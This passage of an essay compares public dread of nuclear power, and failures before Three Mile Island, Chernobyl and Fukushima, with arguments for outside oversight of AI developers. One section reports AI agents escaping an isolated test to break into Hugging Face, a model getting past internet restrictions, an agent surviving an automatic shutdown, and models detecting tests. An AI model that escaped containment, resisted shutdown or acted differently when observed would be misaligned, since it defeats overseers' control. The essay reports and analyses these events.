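The word "nuclear" can also put people off for reasons other than dread, such as waste or overruns at a local plant. Since the shares had to add up to 100%, some people may have chosen less nuclear power because the word "solar" appealed to them. Still, the experiment shows that correcting people's beliefs about past deaths wouldn't remove the whole effect, because both groups had seen the figures for those deaths.

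The researchers doubted that safer designs alone would win people over. Vaishnav and Abdulla told Grist that they were as interested in how people think about risk as in the facts, and noted earlier research suggesting that lectures and engineering improvements do little to reduce dread. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article is more hopeful about education and recommends comparing nuclear power with other risks.

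### A mistake or a value

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks fear of this kind often reflects what he calls probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people concentrate on how bad it would be and hardly notice how unlikely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. Sunstein wants governments to respect people's considered values but not to act on their errors about probability.

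The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argued in *Risk Within Reason* that society overreacts to vivid but improbable risks and to hard-to-estimate risks from new technologies, while neglecting voluntary risks such as driving and diet. They added that people are likely to demand extravagant protection when they don't share the cost. This fits a reactor's neighbours fairly well, since they would gain most from another safety system and pay only a small part of its cost.

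Slovic thinks the public has a richer idea of risk than most experts do. He considers it reasonable to care whether victims consented, whether a disaster could destroy a whole community and whether the people running a plant are trustworthy. A count of deaths leaves out all of this, as well as the people who had to leave their homes around Fukushima.

The ratings for X-rays support his argument. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but the 2013 group gave them a risk score of only 20. Patients benefit directly from an X-ray and usually trust the person giving it, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article lists both as conditions for accepting a risk. So people don't seem to fear every source of radiation.

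Ordinary electricity is harder for Slovic to explain. The same group thought its risks were nearly as involuntary as those of nuclear power (4.24 compared with 5.08), but gave it a risk score of 33, about half of nuclear power's. If consent matters so much, coal smoke ought to worry people more. Perhaps they weren't thinking of it, because the instructions mentioned electrocution and the danger to coal miners but not air pollution. In that case, part of the gap between nuclear power and other sources of electricity comes from missing information, as Sunstein would expect.

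The two positions overlap more than their supporters sometimes admit. Someone who expects a meltdown to kill 100,000 people is making a factual claim that evidence can correct, but a person who knows the likely toll and still considers a forced evacuation worse than scattered deaths from smoke isn't necessarily mistaken. Abdulla's experiment can't show which position is right, because Sunstein could call the fear that remains after people see the facts a bias, while Slovic could say that people care about more than those facts.

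The disagreement matters when a regulator puts a price on safety. A $2 million filter that prevents one person-sievert of radiation exposure fails the NRC's cost-benefit test, but it would pass if a death from radiation counted about four times as much as other deaths. British safety officials have in the past counted cancer deaths double, partly because people dread cancer, but the filter would still fail at that weight. Slovic's view can therefore justify somewhat stricter rules for reactors than a death count alone would, but not unlimited strictness.

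### Fear at the ballot box and in the rule book

The accelerationist argument holds only if public fear produced the rules that made reactors expensive, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Fear has stopped individual plants. In November 1978, before any of the famous accidents, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. At Shoreham, the county's refusal to take part in an evacuation plan helped keep a finished plant closed. But these decisions were about whether to have a reactor at all, and it isn't obvious that less fear would have made parts such as pipe supports cheaper for American plants.

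American voters of the 1970s weren't clearly hostile to nuclear power. In 1976 Californians voted about two to one against a measure to restrict it, and voters in six other states rejected similar proposals that year. The California campaign still changed the law, because the legislature, trying to head off the measure, had just barred new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. Safety requirements were also tightening throughout this period. If fear drove that, it was mainly fear among a committed minority who went to hearings and to court, or among the regulators themselves.

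Regulators have also resisted public fear. The NRC declined to require filtered vents in the years after Fukushima, when the pressure to do so was presumably greatest. But American nuclear plants cost more to build in places with pro-environmental attitudes, which suggests that local opinion can affect a project without any change in the national rules.

Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) drew a blunter conclusion from Abdulla's experiment, that high costs were a bigger obstacle to nuclear power than public fear. That was fair in 2019, when hardly any American company wanted to order a reactor, even where the neighbours would have welcomed one. But fear may have helped to raise those costs decades earlier. The accelerationists' claim that the rules came from fear is still a plausible guess, with better support for particular sites than for the NRC's technical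 requirements.

### Support near its record

American support for nuclear power has grown. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% of Americans favoured using it for electricity in March 2025, up from 55% two years earlier. The record is 62%, set in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion* reports a longer rise, from about half of Americans in the 1980s and 1990s to three-quarters in 2024. Those figures come from Bisconti Research, which has long polled for the nuclear industry and tends to find more support than Gallup does.

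Americans have become more supportive of nuclear power, but most would still oppose a plant in their own area. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46% want more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019 and the most since Gallup first asked in 2013. It also reports that 53% would oppose a local plant, down from 63% in 2001 and 2005. Among those who want more emphasis on nuclear power, 71% would favour a plant in their area.

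Opposition to a local nuclear plant hardly varies with education. Gallup (2026) found that 52% of college graduates oppose one, compared with 51% of people who didn't go beyond high school, which suggests that fear of reactors doesn't come mainly from ignorance. Women are much more likely than men to be opposed, at 67% to 38%. Slovic and others found similar gaps between men and women in the 1990s, and thought that differences in trust and in power over decisions explained them better than differences in knowledge.

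People's need for energy seems to affect their views too. Bisconti Research (2026) found that support for nuclear power rises as people see energy as a more serious problem. People can evidently dread a technology and still want their country to use it, since they rated nuclear power as highly dreaded in 2013, only three years after support had reached its record.

According to Pacific Standard, some researchers think fear of nuclear power is too deeply rooted to change, while others think that learning about its benefits can change minds. The polls suggest that attitudes can change, since the share of people who want more emphasis on nuclear power rose 14 points in seven years. But the rise came as energy worries grew and technology companies began buying nuclear power, so it doesn't show that education campaigns work.

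### Do people dread AI in the same way?

In March 2026, Gallup asked similarly worded questions about having a nuclear plant or an AI data centre in the respondent's area. Of all respondents, 71% opposed the data centre and 48% strongly opposed it, compared with 53% and 34% for the nuclear plant. Opposition to the plant may have been lower partly because the nuclear question described it as a way to provide electricity, which everyone uses.

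*The axis of US decline*, by the pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis in Faster, Please!, claims that the same activists now oppose AI, data centres and nuclear power. That may be true of some organisations, but public opinion on nuclear plants differs from opinion on data centres. In one poll, 56% of Republicans would favour a local nuclear plant and 63% would oppose a local data centre, so at least 19% must favour the plant and oppose the data centre. The gap between women and men is also smaller for data centres, at 8 points compared with 29 for nuclear plants. Local opponents of data centres seldom mention fear of AI itself, so the poll is weak evidence of whether people fear it.

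Philipp Brauner and colleagues had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate 71 possible uses and effects of AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, much as radiation specialists do with nuclear power. But the participants rated probability, risk, benefit and overall value rather than using the older scales for dread, control and consent, so we can't use their answers to place AI beside nuclear power on Slovic's map.

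Even with the full set of scales, one rating for "AI" might mean very little. People use a spelling checker voluntarily, and its mistakes don't kill anyone. The risk from an AI system that escaped human control would be involuntary, uncontrollable, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, which is close to how people saw nuclear power in 1978. Someone could dread that risk and still use a chatbot every day, just as people accept X-rays but oppose a nearby reactor.

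## The argument that nuclear accidents warn against trusting AI developers

The lesson safety advocates draw from nuclear power is more about the people who run a dangerous technology than the people who fear it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He thinks AI companies should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

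Robinson helped build the system he is criticising. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. He objects to "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that permanently losing control of an AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

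According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he says AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also says that before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

The layers he recommends reduce risk because an accident happens only if all of them fail. Suppose a plant has three safeguards and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a million. But if a single event disables all three one time in 1,000, the plant is only about ten times safer than with one safeguard. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators. An AI agent trying to escape its controls could also defeat several safeguards at once, since it can keep searching for a weakness in each.

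Robinson also wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Bloomberg text reprinted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. The nuclear industry is an awkward model for getting things right the first time, because much of its expertise came from accidents. Sofia Guerra, who defends strict nuclear rules, says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that nuclear energy is safe partly because "we spend a lot of time learning from the things that go wrong". Expertise borrowed from the nuclear industry may therefore help AI companies avoid known kinds of failure, but Robinson's second request, for new science, matters more for unknown kinds.

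### Small failures and narrow margins

Heidy Khlaaf, Guerra's co-author, used to assess the safety of nuclear plants. In a TIME article, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023), she starts from the principle that small failures can combine into a catastrophe, which is why regulators check every part of a nuclear system, down to the concrete. Her example of a small failure is a software bug that contributed to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. The bug silenced alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators didn't realise their power lines were failing.

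Khlaaf infers that companies unable to prevent today's harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, aren't ready to control larger ones. This is a reasonable judgement of their competence, but it doesn't show that the small harms would grow into the large ones. The Ohio bug mattered because the control room was part of a tightly connected grid. A biased hiring program has no obvious connection of that kind to an AI system escaping control.

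She also accuses AI companies of sending conflicting messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed federal licences for AI models above a certain level of capability, much like reactor licences. Yet he had complained that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate, and said that OpenAI would stop operating there if it couldn't comply. Those positions are compatible if today's systems are harmless and future ones aren't. But then somebody has to judge when the danger begins, and a company that sells the systems shouldn't do that alone.

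Khlaaf doesn't want Altman's licences either, because she thinks they would reserve AI for a privileged few. She also saw no scientific basis for predicting when, if ever, human-level AI would arrive. For high-risk uses of AI, she would instead apply nuclear engineers' existing methods to the hardware, software and data.

By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use Chernobyl to argue that nobody should be allowed to build an AI much smarter than people. They focus on a reactor's narrow margin for error. When a reactor runs at steady power, each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. If each generation is 100.06% the size of the last, power rises slowly, because the growth depends on a few neutrons that emerge seconds late. Above about 100.65%, the reaction can grow without those late neutrons, so power rises much faster. In 1961 a small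 American military reactor reached 102.4%, its power doubled every 2.5 milliseconds, and the explosion killed all three operators.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that operators should shut down such a machine as soon as it behaves oddly. At Chernobyl, the operators instead withdrew all but eight of the control rods. They knew that a reactor could explode but had never seen this one change so fast, and according to the book, Soviet staff who didn't perform a scheduled safety test lost their jobs. The reactor's designers were also at fault, because they knew of a flaw in the shutdown system and hadn't properly explained it to the operators. The designers' failure supports the case against trusting assurances more strongly than the operators' recklessness does.

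*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the safety culture in AI as "much worse", and says that developers also understand their machines less well. Its companion site illustrates the difference in understanding with *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, about the first reactor, built in 1942. Enrico Fermi's team let the reactor's radioactivity double every two minutes for 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold rise that the team had predicted. AI developers can't predict in comparable detail what a larger model will do.

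*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes the start-up Mechanize's complaint that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint is fair if the reactor comparison is meant to prove that advanced AI would kill everyone. The comparison better supports the narrower claim that people can know a danger in theory and still take chances with it under pressure.

### A satire that misfired

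None of these writers opposes nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they support it, and so do Khlaaf and Guerra. They can think reactors are safe now and still object to how some people ran them in the past.

This makes nuclear power hard to use in satire. A critic of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, parodied its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards as those abilities grow. In the parody, an imaginary nuclear company with a "responsible nuclear policy" isn't sure how to run its plant safely and would tolerate any accident that killed fewer than 10,000 people.

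A reader replied that a company promising to balance the risks and benefits of nuclear power sounded sensible to him, because society had overreacted to the technology. He said someone could write the same parody about a vaccine manufacturer, and it would discourage people from releasing a vaccine that saves thousands of lives a day. He also couldn't tell whether the parody's figure of 50 deaths at Chernobyl was meant to expose the company's dishonesty or was simply true. The critic found the post too confusing to defend and removed it.

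The reader wanted regulators to weigh costs and benefits, but he wasn't defending AI companies. He thought the costs of AI might include a significant chance of human extinction. His objection makes the nuclear comparison less persuasive to people who think reactors are over-regulated, but it doesn't answer the critic's main complaint, that a company was setting its own limit on how much harm it might do to others.

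### From reactors to AI in five steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. The people who built and ran reactors assured the public that they were safe.
2. Some of those assurances were false, and people inside the industry or government had evidence against them.
3. Commercial, political and career incentives explain why they didn't act on that evidence.
4. AI developers face similar incentives and understand their systems less well.
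5. Outside checks should therefore come before AI companies deploy powerful systems.

An accident is a stronger argument for inspection if the operator already had evidence of the danger, because an inspector with access to the files can find a warning that managers have ignored. But if everyone sincerely believed the reactor was safe, an inspector with the same training might have believed it too. Honest mistakes are still a reason for caution.

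Incentives are harder to establish than false statements. According to DailyAI, Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1955 that "our great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth. Since the commission had to promote reactors as well as regulate them, the remark suggests that it worried about being too strict. But the remark doesn't prove that Libby ignored a danger he knew about, and he may have been right about the regulation.

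For AI, some of the best evidence about incentives comes from employees. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems follow human intentions, resigned and accused the company of putting safety behind "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). A month later, current and former employees of three leading companies warned in a letter of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to the New York Post (2024). People who resign or sign letters aren't typical employees, since those who think their company is careful have less reason to speak out. But they have inside knowledge, and Robinson made much the same complaint more than two years later. He blamed the company's speed and confidence, and described his former colleagues as smart people who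 try to make good choices.

The comparison also relies on selected cases. Yudkowsky and Soares list times when people minimised catastrophic risks, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, replies that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, including Malthus's population disaster, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, though he adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Y2K is a poor example, because programmers spent years fixing the bug before it could do its damage. Measuring how often developers' assurances fail would require counting the ones that proved true as well.

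The argument can still hold if most assurances are true, but only if the false ones are very harmful and hard for outsiders to recognise in time.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, were taking a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. They coordinated and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Altman called it OpenAI's "most severe" incident. According to later reports, a model at OpenAI got past restrictions on its internet access, and an automatic shutdown failed to stop an agent.

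Anthropic has had trouble too. It disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of test runs. The two companies are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them, but that total includes failed attempts and events in internal tests, so it is a poor measure of how often agents reached anyone else's computers.

These cases are good evidence that developers understand their systems less well than they think, since the companies believed the tests were isolated. They are much weaker evidence that managers suppress warnings. They also fit Khlaaf's principle about small failures better than her doubts about larger ones, because one weak barrier can let an agent reach the next.

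The fifth premise has a problem with timing, because the agents reached Hugging Face during a test and a check before deployment could have come too late. Chernobyl's reactor also exploded during a safety test. Outside evaluators would need to inspect how developers train and test their systems as well as the finished product.

They might also have missed the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't detected. An outside evaluator running the same tests would presumably have passed the model. OpenAI suspended access to it and used what it had learned to design new tests.

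### Developers who warn and disclose

The nuclear comparison is weakened by AI developers' public warnings about their own technology, which reactor manufacturers of the 1960s are unlikely to have given. In 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI founders compared "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, to nuclear energy and suggested an international agency to oversee it, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in 2023 when he and a colleague wondered how to alert people to the significance of machines smarter than humans.

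But a developer can say that AI is dangerous and still ask people to trust the developer to handle it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that after Robinson resigned, a spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI was "making sure our models don't become more capable than we can safely manage". Nuclear operators gave similar assurances, and outsiders need some way to test this one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained in Fortune (2025) that company heads had acknowledged a significant chance of human extinction while continuing to race.

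OpenAI has sometimes acted on its concerns. Constantin reports that the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its internal safety tests. In August 2026 OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested safeguards, according to a statement reprinted in the newsletter thezvi. These decisions are better evidence of good faith than warnings because they delay products that make money, but they don't show what the company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

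Developers also disclosed several of the 2026 incidents themselves, which is evidence against the idea that they hide bad news. But by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed, and outsiders can't easily tell how many others it has missed or kept private.

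Pachocki gives a reason not to wait too long for outside approval. He says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems, but that this mustn't become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument resembles the complaint that delaying reactors left people breathing coal smoke. It is strongest if defenders need the newest models immediately, but an evaluator could meet part of that need by clearing a model for defensive work before its general release.

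Some outside evaluation already exists. OpenAI says it is working more with outside testers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to bring in third-party evaluators as part of a plan that Altman endorsed. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives committed to internal controls and outside analysts after a meeting at the White House. The Straits Times describes this as self-regulation instead of government rules.

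Evaluators with access still lack the power of a nuclear regulator. The NRC can refuse a reactor a licence or order it to shut down, whereas an evaluator working at a company's invitation can only advise unless the company has agreed otherwise. Evaluators also face a difficulty that someone inspecting a reactor valve does not. Robinson points out that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once people are using them.

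## What the industry said before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The case against trusting AI developers depends partly on what people in the nuclear industry knew before its three famous accidents. For each accident, official inquiries largely established what the industry had assured the public, what evidence pointed the other way, who had that evidence, and why they didn't act on it. Somebody had foreseen each danger, but deliberate secrecy explains less than one might expect.

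### The valve that had stuck before

*The China Syndrome*, a film in which managers cover up dangerous faults at a reactor, opened in American cinemas in March 1979, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. The industry dismissed the plot, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Its confidence had some official support, since a government-sponsored study in 1975 had compared the public's risk from reactors to the risk from meteorites.

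At about four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. It should have closed within seconds but stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the operators took it as proof that the valve had closed. Water drained out of the reactor for more than two hours.

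Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the water, and the operators turned them down. They were watching the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the top of the cooling circuit, which they had been trained never to let fill completely. The level was rising, so they thought the reactor had too much water. But water was boiling elsewhere in the circuit, and the steam was pushing the remaining water up into the tank.

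Operators had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a new plant near Toledo, Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied its reactor and the one at Three Mile Island, and Devanney's *A Little Background* describes the two as nearly identical. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the crew cut back the emergency cooling as the pressurizer filled. After about twenty minutes they realised what was happening and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so it produced little decay heat and the fuel survived.

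The evidence reached both the manufacturer and the regulator. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked for clearer instructions to operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that his warning could have prevented the accident but "fell between the cracks". Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at the company's plants, and the company hadn't told its other customers. At the NRC, inspector James Creswell pressed his superiors about Davis-Besse for months. He got to see two NRC commissioners six days before the accident.

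Another department at Babcock & Wilcox had a technical doubt about the engineer's advice, and nobody resolved it, which does not look much like the cover-up in the film. The President's Commission blamed a "mindset". Plants had run for years without visible harm to the public, so the belief that they were safe enough had become a conviction.

That conviction also affected which accidents engineers studied. They had worked hard on the sudden break of a huge pipe and assumed that a plant able to survive it could survive anything smaller. But a huge break happens so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, while small leaks, which are much more common, give operators time to misread them.

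Although the lesson had already been learned once, Davis-Besse again lost cooling water through its relief valve in 1985, after an operator's error and equipment failures had disabled the backup pumps, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2005).

### A shutdown system that could raise the power

The fullest official account of Chernobyl's causes is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7 after the advisory group that wrote it. It reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, who had worked at Chernobyl and so had some reason to defend its staff. The commission wrote that leading designers "kept asserting that the RBMK reactor was extremely safe". Two weaknesses in the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, made this untrue.

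The first was its response to losing water. A chain reaction needs something to slow the neutrons. In most Western reactors the cooling water does this, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water's main effect is to absorb some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons and the reaction speeds up. The higher power makes more steam, which raises the power again.

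Engineers call steam bubbles "voids", and a reactor whose chain reaction speeds up as they form has a positive void coefficient. The RBMK's coefficient was slightly negative with fresh fuel but became strongly positive as the fuel aged. By then, losing all the cooling water would add four to five times the reactivity needed for the chain reaction to grow without delayed neutrons. According to the Soviet commission, the designers accepted this to get more energy from each load of fuel.

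The control rods were the other weakness. Each had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it, which kept water out of the channel when operators raised the rod. But the graphite was shorter than the seven-metre core, so 1.25 metres of water remained below it when the rod was fully raised. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core.

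This fault was minor if only a few rods were fully raised but dangerous when nearly all of them were, especially because they took 18 seconds to insert fully. Later calculations showed that with the equivalent of seven rods left in the core, the shutdown system would add reactivity overall for its first eight seconds.

The operators brought the reactor into that condition while preparing a safety test. They wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam could, as it spun down, power the cooling pumps for a short time after a blackout. The main events went like this:

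1. At 2 p.m. on 25 April, with the reactor at half power, the Kiev grid controller asked for a delay. Operators resumed the power reduction only at 11.10 p.m.
2. At 12.28 a.m. the power fell unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts of heat, around 1% of its full level. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, so the operators withdrew more rods to compensate. They got the power back to 200 megawatts, although the plan called for 700.
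3. By 1.22 a.m. the rods left in the core were equivalent to about eight. The rules required a shutdown at 15, but the operators probably didn't know the figure, which engineers worked out after the accident.
4. At 1.23 a.m. the test began. The turbine slowed, the pumps it powered slowed with it, and less water flowed through the core.
5. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons nobody has established. Within about ten seconds the power had surged and fuel channels had burst.

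The IAEA's advisers didn't claim to know what started the surge, but they thought that increasing steam contributed and that the descending control rods were probably decisive. They also thought the crew had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was far from its planned condition.

### What the designers knew

An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had already damaged an RBMK and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But according to Shteynberg's commission, a commission at the ministry responsible for the reactor's design knew by 1976 that the design was at fault and wanted a faster shutdown system. Ten years later that system still didn't exist, and nobody had told the people running the other RBMK plants what had really happened at Leningrad.

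Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the Chernobyl test and later went to prison for his part in the accident, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the limits on withdrawing control rods were added to the rules after the accident at the Leningrad plant. He said staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the limits were meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. Dyatlov had an interest in saying so, but the IAEA's advisers also concluded that the operators didn't know the limits were essential to a safe shutdown.

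Engineers discovered the fault in the rods in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that exploded two and a half years later. The chief design organisation told the other RBMK plants about it and said it would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but it never did. The IAEA's advisers wrote that people in the industry widely believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, and that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

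The designers withheld the truth about Leningrad, but they circulated the finding about the rods and then did little about it. The second failure is in some ways more worrying, because openness, the usual remedy for secrecy, achieves little if the people who receive a warning don't understand its importance.

The secrecy continued after the explosion. In August 1986 Soviet officials told the IAEA that the main cause was "an extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff. Blaming the design would have caused much more trouble, because the Chernobyl reactor was one of 14 virtually identical ones, which together produced just over half of the country's nuclear electricity (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and revised it six years later, after learning about the rods. Independent experts can repeat a false account if the developer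 chooses what they see.

### The wave TEPCO had calculated

Japanese industry and government had encouraged the belief that a severe nuclear accident could not happen in Japan, which Japanese critics call the "safety myth". The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had built Fukushima Daiichi to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres and in 2002 raised the figure to 5.7 metres. That year a government panel of earthquake specialists warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeast coast, including off Fukushima.

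In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, nearly three times the height the company had prepared for. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and most of the emergency generators and switchboards were in basements. Managers called the calculation hypothetical and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method behind it. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

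The tsunami flooded the basements and the seawater pumps. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power, and it served two reactors that were already shut down for maintenance. At Units 1 and 2 the water also disabled the batteries, so operators lost most of their instruments and couldn't tell how much water was left in the reactors.

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings on the Fukushima accident. In 2012 the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission also used the term "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear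 power, much as the AEC had both regulated and promoted it in the United States.

In the commission's best example, safety officials told companies that they didn't need to plan for a long power failure because it was so unlikely, and then asked the companies to write the justification for that decision.

TEPCO had promised people that its plants were safe, so it found it hard to make them safer without admitting that the promise was false. In 2012 the company said its managers had worried that adding protection against severe accidents would alarm local residents, strengthen lawsuits, and perhaps force it to shut its plants until the work was done.

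Whether TEPCO should have acted on the 2008 figure is still disputed. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) reports the commission's view that the direct causes were foreseeable. But Japanese courts acquitted the former executives who stood trial, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. In 2022 the Supreme Court had ruled that the state owed evacuees no compensation. It reasoned that the earthquake was much larger than predicted and the water came from a different side, so a sea wall designed for the prediction probably wouldn't have stopped the water.

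That is a good argument about the wall but a less convincing reason for doing nothing. TEPCO could also have fitted watertight doors or put a generator and switchboard on the hill behind the plant without an exact forecast of the wave.

### The plant nearer the earthquake

The Onagawa nuclear plant, owned by a different company, Tohoku Electric, was 60 kilometres closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a higher tsunami, 14.3 metres against 13.1, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014). All three of its reactors shut down safely. *Successful Cold Shutdown of Onagawa* (Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata, 2014) reports damage to several pieces of equipment but no release of radioactive material.

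The main difference was the height of the ground. Onagawa stood 14.7 metres above sea level, according to NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan's Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say*. At Fukushima, TEPCO cut a 35-metre-high site down to 10 metres, partly to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater.

Both companies expected waves of about 3 metres when they chose these heights. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of Tohoku Electric, had studied records of old tsunamis and insisted on a site nearly five times that high. No one else on the planning committee wanted this, but the management agreed to it. TEPCO's site was more than three times as high as the waves it expected, and that margin must also have seemed cautious in the 1960s.

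The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014) points out that the two plants had similar reactors and an identical regulatory regime. This supports blaming TEPCO, because a more careful company's plant survived under the same rules. It also counts against the view that regulation is what keeps reactors safe, because the regulator accepted both sites and Onagawa's extra height came from one stubborn man inside the company.

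With slightly worse luck, Onagawa might have become an example of overconfidence too. By the figures above, the water stopped only about 40 centimetres below the level of the site. Tohoku Electric's figures, which allow for the ground sinking by about a metre in the earthquake, give a margin of about 80 centimetres. Seawater still got into part of one reactor building through underground channels and disabled two of that unit's three emergency generators. Onagawa kept one of its five outside power lines, whereas the earthquake cut off all outside power to Fukushima Daiichi.

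TEPCO also owned Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres south of Daiichi. The tsunami hit Daini hard, but its staff brought all four reactors under control. Daini had higher ground, a smaller wave and one surviving power line, so corporate culture alone doesn't explain why Daiichi melted down.

*Learning from non-failure of Onagawa nuclear power station* (2020) credits Onagawa's survival to separate safety cultures for reactors, earthquakes and tsunamis, which developed over the life of the plant. That may well be right, but researchers who start with a plant that survived will usually find something to credit. Hirai's argument for the higher site is stronger evidence because he made it more than forty years before anyone knew the outcome.

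Onagawa helps to rule out national culture as the explanation for the disaster. The chairman of the parliamentary commission wrote that the disaster was "made in Japan" and blamed national habits such as a reluctance to question authority. According to an article from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised in the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics*, Japan has historically credited the same traits for its successes. Onagawa's managers were Japanese too, and an American commission had complained of a dangerous "mindset" among American regulators three decades earlier.

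### Would a Western regulator have allowed it?

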